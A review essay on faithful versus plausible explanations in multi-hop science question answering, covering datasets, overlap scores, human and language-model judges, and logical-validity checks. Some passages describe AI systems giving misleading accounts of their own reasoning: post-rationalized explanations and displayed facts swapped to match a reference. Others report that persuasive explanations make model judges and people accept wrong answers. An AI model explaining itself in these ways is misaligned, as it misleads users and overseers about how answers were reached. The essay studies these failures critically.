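# Faithfulness and plausibility of machine-generated explanations in multi-hop science question answering, and how each is scored

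## Science questions, explanations, and the difference between faithful and plausible

Multi-hop science question answering is the task of answering a science question by combining two or more facts. The questions mostly come from school exams or imitate them, and each offers several answer options. Researchers use "explanation" to mean whatever the system shows the user in support of its answer, such as the facts it combined. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. An explanation can have one property without the other, and a reader usually can't tell from the text alone.

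### How a retrieval-based system picks an answer

The simplest kind of solver looks for text that already states the answer. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) describes one built on a search engine. For each answer option, the solver combines the question and the option into a single query and searches a large collection of web text. It considers only sentences that share at least one content word with the question and one with the option, and it picks the option whose best-matching sentence has the highest search score. This works for "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", because many web pages state that barometers measure air pressure. It fails on a question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but the collection has no sentence stating this, and Clark and colleagues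 class the question as multi-hop.

Solvers for multi-hop questions keep the search and add a step that combines the results. *ExplanationLP* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2020), for example, joins the question to each option to form a hypothesis, then retrieves a few dozen facts for each hypothesis from two collections. One holds central facts (also called abstract facts), which state the science that the question tests, and the other holds grounding facts, which link that science to the things named in the question. In an example about friction, grounding facts link "stick" to "object" and "rubbing together" to "move against". These links connect the question to the central fact that friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other.

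The retrieved facts and the hypothesis become the nodes of a graph, with edges between nodes that share words. More shared words generally make for a heavier edge. Overlap between two grounding facts counts against them, so that the chosen facts cover more of the question. An optimiser then searches for the heaviest connected group of facts that obeys certain rules: the group must include the question, it may hold only a limited number of central facts, and a grounding fact gets in only if it links the question to a central fact or two central facts to each other. Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *A Differentiable Integer Linear Programming Solver for Explanation-Based Natural Language Inference*, give the general rule for solvers of this family. The weight of a candidate group G* is the sum of its edge weights:

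W(G*) = Σ W(e), over all edges e in G*

The solver finds the heaviest permitted group for each hypothesis and answers with the option whose group weighs most. The facts in that group serve as the explanation.

Such a system displays the facts whose weights made the option win, which seems a good start for faithfulness. But the weights measure shared words and, in the 2024 system, the similarity of the sentences' numerical representations. A reader takes the fact about friction as a step in an argument, while the solver scores it as a well-connected node.

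Many other systems use a language model to combine the facts. *QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2019) used the language model BERT to score each answer option alongside the question and retrieved sentences, then chose the option with the highest score. The facts are in the input, but the design doesn't show which ones affected the score or whether they helped. In the *ExplanationLP* experiments, the larger version of BERT answered 47% of test questions correctly with no retrieved facts and 27% with fifty, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

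The search itself is also harder for multi-hop questions, because one of the facts needed may share no words with the question. Khot and colleagues use this example: "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?" The correct option is "electricity production", and two facts lead to it:

- Differential heating of air produces wind.
- Wind is used for producing electricity.

The word "wind" connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. Khot and colleagues therefore search twice. The first search uses the question and the option, and can find the first fact. The second looks for sentences that contain both a new word from that fact ("wind") and a word from the question or option that the fact lacks ("electricity"). A single search put both intended facts among its top ten sentences for 2.9% of their questions, compared with 44.4% for the double search.

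### The question sets and the three forms of explanation

Five sets of questions supply most of the material for research on these explanations.

| Question set | Questions | Reference explanation for each question |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 7,787 (2,590 Challenge, 5,197 Easy) | None |
| OpenBookQA | 5,957 | One core fact, from a "book" of 1,326 |
| QASC | 9,980 | Two facts, plus the statement they combine into |
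| WorldTree V2 | 5,114 | Six facts on average, at most sixteen |
| EntailmentBank | 1,840 | A tree, on average 7.6 statements in 3.2 steps |

ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge), the set Clark and colleagues released, takes its questions from real exams for American pupils in grades 3 to 9, roughly ages 8 to 13. Its Challenge part contains the questions that both the search-based solver described above and another simple program got wrong. This second program picks the option whose words most often occur near the question's words.

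The other datasets come with gold explanations, which are reference explanations that human annotators wrote or assembled for the correct answer. OpenBookQA has only part of one for each question. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, gave crowd workers a core science fact, such as that metal conducts heat, and had them write a four-option question applying it to a new situation. One question asks which of several objects would let the most heat through, and the answer is a steel spoon. The workers also noted a second fact that the question needed, but these notes were often incomplete or irrelevant, and Mihaylov and colleagues warn against treating them as gold.

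Each QASC question has eight options and is built from exactly two facts. A worker received one fact, searched a corpus of 17 million sentences for a second that combined with it, and wrote a question from the combination, leaving out the linking word. When Khot and colleagues checked 50 questions, 7 needed only one fact and 4 used neither of the two, so even in QASC a correct answer is weak evidence that a system combined two facts.

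WorldTree has much longer explanations. *WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first 1,680, and *WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020) roughly tripled the collection. Later work often uses fewer questions. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021) counts 4,376 in the training, development and test sets together. Annotators labelled every fact with its role. For example, one question asks what happens to water molecules as water starts to freeze, and the answer is that they decrease in speed. One central fact is that molecules move more slowly as a substance gets colder. A grounding fact is that water is a kind of substance. Facts such as "to slow down means to decrease speed" are labelled "lexical glue", and are included only because the annotation rules require every fact to share words with the question,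 the answer or another fact. An average explanation has 2.4 central facts, 1.6 grounding facts and 1.3 pieces of lexical glue, so the number of facts usually overstates the number of steps of scientific reasoning.

EntailmentBank also records the order in which facts are combined. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), trained annotators arranged facts, mostly from WorldTree, into trees for a random selection of ARC questions. Each step combines two or more statements into a conclusion that a person would normally accept. For example, if reflective objects reflect light and a mirror is a reflective object, then a mirror reflects light. That conclusion can then be used in the next step, and the last step reaches the question's answer. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the longest have seventeen.

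These sets overlap a good deal. WorldTree and EntailmentBank both take their questions from ARC, the OpenBookQA "book" is a selection of WorldTree's central facts, and many of QASC's starting facts also come from WorldTree. Good results on several of them are therefore less independent than they look.

Explanations in this field take three forms. The first is a set of selected facts, as in QASC or WorldTree, which does not specify how the facts fit together. The second is a tree of inferences, which links facts through specific intermediate conclusions and so contains more that can be wrong. The third is free text that a language model writes in its own words, either after the answer as a justification or before it as reasoning text, called a chain of thought. Free text is the most flexible form, and none of it has to come from a retrieved source.

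### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which draws on earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with an add-on component trained on human-written explanations to produce similar text for the model's decisions. The training rewards resemblance to human writing but does not tie the text to how the model decided.

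Plausibility depends on the reader. Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with the question of which characteristic would best help a tree survive a forest fire. The answer is thick bark. A science teacher may need to be told only that bark is a protective covering. A pupil may also need the fact that thicker things resist damage better, and a five-year-old would have to learn that fire harms trees. WorldTree's explanations are written for a level of knowledge below the five-year-old's, which accounts for much of their length. Faithfulness does not vary with the reader, since it concerns the explanation and the system that gave the answer.

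Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge has no reason to look further. They also think that human ratings and gold labels measure plausibility, since both depend on what people think the model should have done.

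Much of Jacovi and Goldberg's paper argues against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates a process and leaves things out, so the two will differ for some inputs. A counterexample can nearly always be found, so almost every method fails a strict definition. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, which can be as small as a single question. This seems right to us, because a user with one answer in front of them needs to know how faithful the explanation of that answer is, and an average over a test set helps only indirectly.

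More recent work keeps these definitions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. Many retrieval toolkits confusingly use "faithfulness" to mean groundedness, which is whether the retrieved text supports the system's statements.

### Truth and logical support

Two further properties concern only the text of an explanation: whether its statements are correct (factual truth) and whether the answer follows from them (logical support).

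An explanation can support an answer even if part of it is false. Suppose that, in the wind example, a system instead explains "electricity production" by stating that differential heating of air produces coal and that coal is used for producing electricity. The first statement is false, but the pair supports the answer as well as the original pair did. True statements can also fail to support an answer. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024), annotators scored factuality, relevance, and completeness separately. For the claim that a suit of armor conducts electricity, one set of premises got top marks for factuality and relevance but a middling mark for completeness, because no premise stated that the armor is made of metal.

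Premises can also logically support a conclusion without explaining it in the ordinary sense. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, describe two well-known cases from the philosophy of science. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, if John Jones is male and takes birth control pills, and males who take them do not get pregnant, it validly follows that he will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

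A faithful explanation need not be true or logically support the answer. Suppose a solver picks "erosion prevention" for the wind question because it retrieved the facts that heating air makes wind and that wind causes erosion, and the shared word "erosion" decided the score. Those two facts are a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. They are useful to an engineer because they don't support the answer, which reveals that the solver matched a word and missed that the option is about preventing erosion.

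### One question, four explanations

The same question can illustrate every combination of faithful and plausible. Suppose in each case that the system answers "electricity production", which is correct.

In the *faithful and plausible* case, the system retrieves the two facts about wind, combines them, and chooses the option because of them. Without them, it would have chosen another option. It shows these two facts as its explanation.

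In the second case, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A language model favours the option because "harnessed" tends to occur near words about energy in its training text, and this option fits that pattern best. The system then searches for facts that connect the question to the chosen option, finds the two about wind, and shows the user the same two sentences as in the first case. Researchers call this post-rationalization, which means attaching a fitting explanation to an answer reached by other means.

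An explanation can be *faithful but implausible*. Suppose the model takes the same shortcut, and the system reports that "harnessed" usually goes with energy and that this option is about energy. This accurately describes what happened, but it would persuade few readers that heating air has anything to do with electricity.

The model takes the shortcut again, and the system shows the sentence "Electricity flows through metal wires". This explanation is neither faithful nor plausible, because the sentence played no part in the choice and does not connect the question to the answer.

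Checks for truth and logical support can separate the first two cases from the last two. The two facts about wind are true and support the answer, while the displays in the last two cases give it no real support. But the first two cases have identical text, so no check on the text alone can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires examining the process, for example by removing the facts and seeing whether the answer changes.

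Real systems also produce cases between faithful and unfaithful. A language model might answer using both facts about wind from its parametric knowledge (what it stored during training), without using the retrieved sentences. The two displayed facts would then match the science behind the answer but misstate where the system got it. Whether that counts as faithful depends on what the user wants to know, which is another reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes or no.

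### What high accuracy changes

When these question sets were new, the main problem was getting the answers right. None of the systems that Clark and colleagues tried in 2018 did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge part of ARC. The best system in the original QASC experiments reached 73% accuracy, compared with 93% for humans. Leading models now answer nearly all school-level science questions correctly.

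Answering and explaining did not improve together. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) reports that the best accuracy on QASC at the time was up to 90%. It compares this with eQASC, a companion dataset with ten automatically generated explanations per question, which annotators marked as valid or invalid. Only 76% of questions had at least one valid explanation. A separate program generated those explanations, so the gap is not evidence that the answering systems were unfaithful. It does suggest that systems could often answer correctly when a program built to find explanations had failed.

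The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations matters more when solvers are highly accurate. When a solver got half its questions wrong, a poor process often showed up as a wrong answer. Wrong answers are now rare on school science questions, so they reveal less about the process. A model that has the right answer can usually also write the textbook explanation for it, however it reached that answer, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence about the process.

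A machine's reasons for choosing an answer about wind matter little, but Jansen and colleagues had other uses in mind when they built WorldTree. They named science and medicine as fields where users need grounds for trust and a way to catch serious errors. A doctor reading a machine's explanation may not have an answer key to check it against.

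## Scoring plausibility against reference explanations and human judgement

Most published scores for explanations of science questions measure plausibility by how closely an explanation resembles a gold one. A program counts how many of the gold facts the system found. This method is easy to run and repeatable, but it gives lower scores to good explanations that differ from the gold one. Researchers therefore also measure plausibility by asking people, or language models standing in for people, to judge explanations directly.

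### Scores for ranked facts

Many systems produce a ranking instead of a finished explanation. Given a question and its correct answer, they order every fact in a collection (about 9,000 in WorldTree) from most to least useful. Precision@K is the share of the top K facts that belong to the gold explanation. If a system ranks the three facts of a gold explanation first, third and sixth, its precision@1 is 1, its precision@3 is 2/3, and its precision@5 is 2/5.

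The choice of K is awkward because gold explanations vary in length. A question with only two gold facts can't score above 0.4 at K = 5, however good the system is. Average precision (AP) gets around this by taking the precision at the rank of each gold fact and averaging the results:

AP = (1/|G|) × Σ precision@rank(g), over all facts g in the gold explanation G

For the question above, AP is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72. Suppose a second question has two gold facts, which the system ranks second and fourth. AP is then (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.50. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over all questions, which is 0.61 for these two.

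MAP was the official score of a 2019 competition on WorldTree. *Hybrid Autoregressive Inference for Scalable Multi-hop Explanation Regeneration* (Valentino, Thayaparan and colleagues, 2021) compares systems on the competition's 1,240 test questions. BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, scored 43.0 out of 100, and the best system using BERT scored 57.1. The paper's own system, which adds one fact at a time and searches again, scored 56.2 and ran about fifty times faster. All the versions tested did worse on questions with longer gold explanations, probably because each added fact can lead the explanation off topic.

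For short explanations, it is often enough to score precision@1, the share of questions for which a system ranks a valid explanation first. *METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports this score on eQASC, where the system picks one of a question's candidate explanations. METGEN scored 56% and two comparison systems scored about 52%, excluding questions that had no valid candidate.

### Relevance and completeness

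A user sees a handful of facts and not a ranking of thousands. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, by Peter Jansen and three co-authors, defines two scores for whole explanations:

- Relevance is the share of facts in the system's explanation that bear on the question.
- Completeness is the share of facts in the gold explanation that the system's explanation also contains.

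An explanation with eight facts, six of them relevant, has a relevance (R) of 0.75. If it contains three of the six gold facts, its completeness (C) is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2RC/(R + C), which is 0.6 here. A stricter, binary completeness score is 1 if the explanation contains every gold fact that science teachers consider important, and 0 otherwise.

A system can raise its completeness by showing more facts. When Jansen's team pooled the output of three systems, the pooled explanations averaged 30 facts, which is five times the length of a typical gold explanation and more than most readers would want for a school science question. Their completeness was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the best single system, and they had the highest F1 on the binary version. Relevance dropped only to 0.65, because many facts in the collection have some bearing on any given question.

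### The facts that gold explanations leave out

Jansen's team had built systems whose explanations looked good to them but scored badly. Their main example is the question of what will most likely occur when trees are cleared from the land. The answer is soil erosion. The gold explanation says that a tree is a kind of plant, that roots are part of a plant, that plant roots inhibit soil erosion, and that removing an inhibitor causes the process to happen. One of their systems instead selected these facts:

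- Soil erosion is when wind or water moves soil.
- Tree roots decrease soil erosion.
- As deforestation increases, soil erosion will increase.
- A deforested area is where humans cut down trees.
- Clearing a forest means cutting down trees.

This is a good explanation, and many people would find it easier to follow than the gold one. But the two share no facts, so every score based on overlap is zero.

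To find out how common this is, the team asked three science teachers, each with 8 to 20 years of experience, to rate facts for about 4,400 WorldTree questions. Rating all 9,000 facts for every question would have taken some 40 million judgements, so the team used two language models to select the 20 most promising facts each for each question, then added any gold facts that both missed. This gave about 29 facts per question and 126,000 in total. Two teachers independently rated each fact as core (3), important (2), extra detail (1) or irrelevant (0).

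The teachers rated 98.5% of the original annotators' gold facts relevant. They also found 80,600 relevant facts missing from the gold explanations, about 18 per question and four times as many as those explanations contain.

The total of 80,600 relevant facts is somewhat generous. The two teachers gave the same rating only 61% of the time, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.46 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Most disagreements were by a single level, but the team averaged the two ratings and rounded up, so a fact counted as relevant even if one teacher had called it irrelevant. Nearly half of the 80,600 are also only "extra detail". A more informative count is the 43,600 facts that came out as important or core. That is about ten per question, still more than the six in an average gold explanation.

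Adding the teachers' ratings changed which system scored highest. Against the original gold facts, a ranking system built on the language model RoBERTa had a MAP of 0.57 and another, TFR-BERT, had 0.49. When every fact rated important or core counted as correct, RoBERTa rose to 0.61 and TFR-BERT to 0.63. This is partly because TFR-BERT had trained on the teachers' ratings and RoBERTa on the original gold explanations, so each outscored the other on the kind of reference it had learned from.

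The teachers rated single facts, so their ratings don't measure whether a set of facts explains an answer completely. To assess that, Jansen's team judged whole explanations for 50 questions by hand. They compared TFR-BERT with a text generator based on the language model T5 and with a system that fills in hand-written patterns called schemas. All three produced about eight facts per question. An explanation counted as complete if its facts led from question to answer without significant gaps, whether or not they matched the gold facts.

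| System | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, by hand | Binary completeness, automatic | Binary completeness, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 generator | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Schemas | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Completeness at least doubled for every system when people judged the explanations by hand, but the automatic scores had underestimated some systems more than others. The schema system scored clearly higher than the T5 generator on the automatic measures, while human judges gave the two the same completeness and nearly the same relevance.

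The hand evaluation covered only 50 questions, so each completeness figure is uncertain by roughly 14 percentage points either way, and "equal" here means that the study could not detect a difference between the two systems. One of the researchers made the initial completeness judgements, although a teacher who checked them agreed on 89%. Neither limitation casts much doubt on the main result, because the automatic and human scores differ by 23 to 36 points.

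More references would help, but probably not enough. Annotators can check a list of alternatives for two-fact explanations, as they did for eQASC, but with six or more facts there are too many valid combinations to list. The teachers also said it was hard to rate a fact without seeing the rest of the explanation.

### Scores for entailment trees

A tree can go wrong in more ways than a set of facts, so Dalvi and colleagues score EntailmentBank trees on several dimensions. A program first matches each intermediate conclusion in the system's tree to the gold conclusion that rests on the most similar set of starting facts. It then computes these scores:

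- *Leaves*: whether the tree starts from the same facts as the gold tree.
- *Steps*: whether each step combines the same statements as a step in the gold tree.
- *Intermediates*: whether each intermediate conclusion means the same as the matching gold conclusion. BLEURT, a trained model that rates how similar two sentences are, decides this. A pair counts as a match if its rating is above 0.28, a threshold that the researchers chose using 300 pairs they had labelled by hand.
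- *Overall*: 1 if the leaves, steps and intermediates are all perfect, and 0 otherwise.

For leaves, steps and intermediates, the program reports both F1 and the share of trees that are entirely correct.

The results depend heavily on the system's input. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters produced a perfect tree for 35.3% of test questions when given exactly the facts in the gold tree, 25.6% when irrelevant facts were mixed in, and 2.9% when it had to search the whole collection.

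The overall score has the same weakness as completeness. Suppose the gold tree goes from three facts to the answer in one step, but a system combines the first two facts into an intermediate conclusion, then combines that with the third to reach the answer. The system's tree scores 100% on leaves and 0% on steps, so its overall score is 0, although the reasoning is just as good. When Dalvi and colleagues judged 50 trees by hand, they accepted 58% as valid, compared with 35.6% on the automatic score.

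METGEN, the system by Hong and colleagues, shows how this can distort a comparison. It builds trees step by step, combining exactly two statements each time. In 26% of the test questions, the gold tree has a step that combines three or more, so METGEN must score zero overall on those questions. On 100 questions with only the gold facts as input, the automatic score was 36% for METGEN and 35% for each of two other systems. Human judges accepted 53% of METGEN's trees and 46% and 47% of the others'. The gap was therefore six or seven percentage points under human judgement and only one under the automatic score, though the larger gap could be due to chance.

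Automatic scores can also be wrong because of software bugs. Hong and colleagues found that the official scoring program marked a tree's intermediate conclusions as all correct even when some gold conclusions were missing. The figure originally published for the 11-billion-parameter model was 52.9%, and a later version of the EntailmentBank results gives 38.5%.

### Asking people

People can recognise a good explanation that no annotator thought of, but their judgements depend on what they are asked. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked about plausibility most directly in *Lost in Interpretation*. Their raters saw an input, a model's prediction and its explanation, and scored from 1 to 5 how convincingly the explanation justified the prediction. Other researchers ask whether each step follows, whether anything is missing, or whether the reader trusts the answer.

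Annotators seem to agree more when the question is narrower. The science teachers reached a kappa of 0.46 on a four-level scale, where the line between "important" and "extra detail" is partly a matter of taste. The three students who judged METGEN's trees only had to say whether they were valid, and reached a kappa of 0.76 for whole trees and 0.85 for single steps.

Plausibility ratings also depend on the rater's expertise, which most studies ignore, according to Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) in *From Plausible to Actionable*. In their example, a lay reader finds a medical explanation convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Averaging their ratings would represent neither reader's judgement. The paper also objects to using one human explanation as the standard, because people explain the same decision in different ways.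 Its example is hate speech, where annotators disagree about the label, but the soil-erosion question has the same problem even though nobody disputes the answer.

A larger worry is that an explanation changes what people think of the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. The five groups of 25 participants differed in what they saw alongside each answer. The last column below was calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

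| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An explanation arguing that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning texts persuade people without informing them, but their data support only a weaker claim. Explanations in favour of the answer made people accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, but the increase was larger for correct answers (14 points, against about 5). False trust, which the study defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47%. Each group made only about a hundred judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few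 points mean little. The most encouraging result was for two-sided arguments, because people who saw them accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the group with no explanation.

The participants also rated how well each display helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They rated the reasoning texts and their summaries lowest, although these were the only displays that came from the model's own working. People's sense of having understood a process is evidently a poor guide to where an explanation came from.

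Arguments can change people's opinions even on familiar subjects. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for or against particular options in 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. People then rated how plausible each option was, from 1 to 5. An argument for a wrong option raised its average rating by almost half a point, while an argument against the correct option lowered its rating by more than a full point. Even arguments for the correct option lowered its rating, by 0.26 points on one question set and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that people begin to doubt something obvious when someone argues for it at length. The participants rated answers rather than explanations, but people who rate explanations usually see the answer too.

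### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. Arguments can shift these models' ratings too. Palta and colleagues gave 17 models the same options and arguments they had given people. Arguments for wrong options raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice the effect on people.

The most detailed evidence comes from questions about images. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge whether answers about medical images, charts and photographs were correct, and varied only the explanation. The judges rejected 42% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 30% when they saw an ordinary explanation written to support the answer. Deliberate persuasion techniques, including threats, worked no better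 on average than a plain justification.

The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 13% instead of 23%. They therefore told right from wrong about as well as before, but were more willing to accept answers. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so the problem is easy to miss. Empty text in the form of an explanation did not have this effect, so the content mattered. Two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. The other four rejected somewhat fewer, and the open models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average. The effect may be smaller for text-only science questions, where a strong model can usually work out the answer itself.

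Model judges and people can also disagree about what makes an explanation good. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compares their ratings of interpretations of people's statements. The model gave low marks to interpretations that went beyond the speaker's literal words, even when human raters thought the inference was right. It gave top marks to some that stayed close to the wording but seemed empty to people. The study calls this rating "faithfulness", meaning agreement with the source text. If model judges score science explanations the same way, they will favour facts that repeat the question's words over facts that supply the missing link.

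### Measuring plausibility and faithfulness together

Few studies measure both faithfulness and plausibility on the same explanations. The clearest example is by Banerjee and colleagues, though it does not use science questions. They gave two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, checking claims against evidence, and detecting hate speech. The inputs were in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali. For each input, the model gave its prediction, quoted the words it had relied on, and wrote an explanation in either the input's language or English.

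The plausibility score measures the overlap between the quoted words and those that human annotators had marked as the reason. Its correlation with direct ratings of how convincing the explanations were was 0.67. The faithfulness score measures how often the model's prediction changed when the quoted words were masked. If the prediction rarely changes, the model probably did not need those words.

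Asking for the explanation in English made the quoted words less necessary to the prediction in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and the drop was statistically significant in 19. Overlap with the human annotations rose in 16 of the 24 and fell in the other eight. For Hindi inputs on the first task, for example, Qwen's overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.47, while the share of predictions that changed when the quoted words were masked fell from 72% to 46%. Prediction accuracy hardly changed.

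So plausibility and faithfulness can move in opposite directions when only the language of the explanation changes. This does not show that more plausible explanations are generally less faithful. On hate speech, overlap fell about as often as it rose, and in half of the individual cases both properties got worse. The models were also small, and the inputs were machine translations. But a researcher who measured only overlap would often have concluded that English explanations were better.

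Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, come close to measuring faithfulness and plausibility together in medicine. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 exam questions and found that removing one step of the stated reasoning changed the answer only about 10% of the time. Five physicians and ten lay people also rated the models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. Because the ratings and the removal tests used different questions, they can't show whether the more convincing explanations were less faithful. Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as an assessment of faithfulness, but they are better described as expert plausibility, because the physicians judged qualities such as logical consistency and medical accuracy from the text.

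### Why these scores don't measure faithfulness

All of these scores depend on the text of the explanation and on someone's view of what a good explanation contains. None uses information about how the system reached its answer. So in the wind example, the system that used the two facts and the one that found them afterwards both get perfect precision, relevance and completeness, and a human rater would find their explanations equally convincing.

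In much of this research, the system doesn't choose the answer it explains. In the standard tasks on WorldTree and EntailmentBank, it receives the question with the correct answer and has to supply supporting facts. A high score shows that the system is good at finding reasons for an answer it has been given, which is the skill that post-rationalization requires.

Valentino and colleagues also used their methods to choose answers, by building an explanation for each option and picking the option whose explanation scored highest. One version combined word matching with a language model's sentence representations. As the number of retrieval steps increased from one to four, its MAP on the development questions, which measures how closely its rankings matched the gold explanations for correct answers, rose from 51.5 to 56.1, but its accuracy in choosing answers fell from 59% to 45%.

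A faithful explanation can score lower on overlap with the gold explanation than an unfaithful one. The solver that picked "erosion prevention" did so because it had retrieved the facts that heating air makes wind and that wind causes erosion. If it shows those two facts, only one matches the gold explanation, so its precision is 0.5. If it replaces the erosion fact with the one about producing electricity before displaying them, its precision rises to 1, but the explanation no longer shows why it chose its answer. Comparing the displayed facts with the chosen answer would expose the mismatch, and some researchers do combine gold facts with the correctness of the answer to get what they call a faithfulness score.

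## Checking whether an explanation logically supports its answer

Comparing an explanation with a gold one is a poor test of logical support if the gold explanation itself doesn't support the answer. A direct check tests whether the answer follows from the statements shown, so it needs no gold explanation. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, applied this check to samples of gold explanations, and most of those for science questions failed.

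### Turning an explanation into an argument

An annotator first sorts the material into premises and a conclusion. The facts in the explanation become premises, along with any scene-setting sentences in the question. The question with its correct answer filled in becomes the conclusion. The annotator then formalizes these sentences, which means translating them into first-order logic, a formal language with exact symbols for words such as "all", "some", "not" and "if". Finally, the annotator decides whether the conclusion follows and picks one of five classes:

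- *Valid and non-redundant*: the conclusion follows and needs every premise.
- *Valid, but redundant premises*: the conclusion follows, but some premises are unnecessary.
- *Missing plausible premise*: the conclusion doesn't follow, but would if one added a reasonable premise.
- *Logical error*: the argument confuses "some" with "all", for example, or reverses an "if".
- *No discernible argument*: the conclusion doesn't follow, and there is no obvious repair.

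The paper's worked example is a WorldTree question about students who are studying bean plants. Changes in the environment affect all of the listed traits except one, and the pupil has to pick the exception from leaf color, seed type, bean production and plant height. The answer is seed type, and the gold explanation has six facts:

1. The type of seed of a plant is an inherited characteristic.
2. Inherited characteristics are the opposite of learned or acquired characteristics.
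3. An organism's environment affects that organism's acquired characteristics.
4. A plant is a kind of organism.
5. A bean plant is a kind of plant.
6. "Trait" is synonymous with "characteristic".

Most readers would accept this explanation. In logic, fact 5 becomes ∀x (beanPlant(x) → plant(x)), which means "for every x, if x is a bean plant, then x is a plant". Verbs become events with participants, so "the environment affects a trait" becomes "there is an event of affecting, in which the environment is the agent and the trait is the thing affected". The conclusion is that no change in a bean plant's environment affects its seed type.

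Facts 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 establish that a bean plant is an organism and that its seed type is a trait it did not acquire. Fact 3 must then show that the environment does not affect such traits, but as written it would still be true if the environment affected every characteristic, including inherited ones. Valentino and colleagues therefore read it charitably as "affects *only* acquired characteristics", from which it follows that the environment does not affect seed type.

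The argument still has a gap, because the question is about *changes in* the environment and the facts are about the environment itself. The missing premise is that if a change in the environment affects something, then the environment affects it. With this premise added, the conclusion follows. If a change affected the seed type, the environment would affect it, so the seed type would be an acquired characteristic, which facts 1 and 2 rule out. The example therefore goes in the third class.

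| Class | WorldTree | QASC |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 12.24% | 17.65% |
| Valid, but redundant premises | 26.53% | 7.84% |
| Missing plausible premise | 38.78% | 21.57% |
| Logical error | 6.12% | 17.65% |
| No discernible argument | 16.33% | 35.29% |
| **All valid arguments** | **38.77%** | **25.49%** |

These figures come from the paper's table. The text puts the share of invalid QASC explanations at 62.74%, but the table puts it at 74.51%, which matches the sum of the three invalid classes. The text also reports a sample of 100 explanations per dataset, but the percentages exactly fit samples of 49 and 51. If those were the sample sizes, 19 of 49 WorldTree explanations and 13 of 51 QASC explanations were valid, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two annotators chose the same class for 70% of the examples they both judged.

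Some of the invalid classes are worse than others. When a premise is missing, it is often one that no reader would need to see stated. Missing premises are also to be expected in WorldTree, since the science teachers found many important facts missing from its gold explanations. Even the two facts about wind need a further premise before "electricity production" strictly follows: if a process produces something useful for a purpose, people can harness the process for that purpose. Dalvi and colleagues held the steps in EntailmentBank only to a looser, everyday standard.

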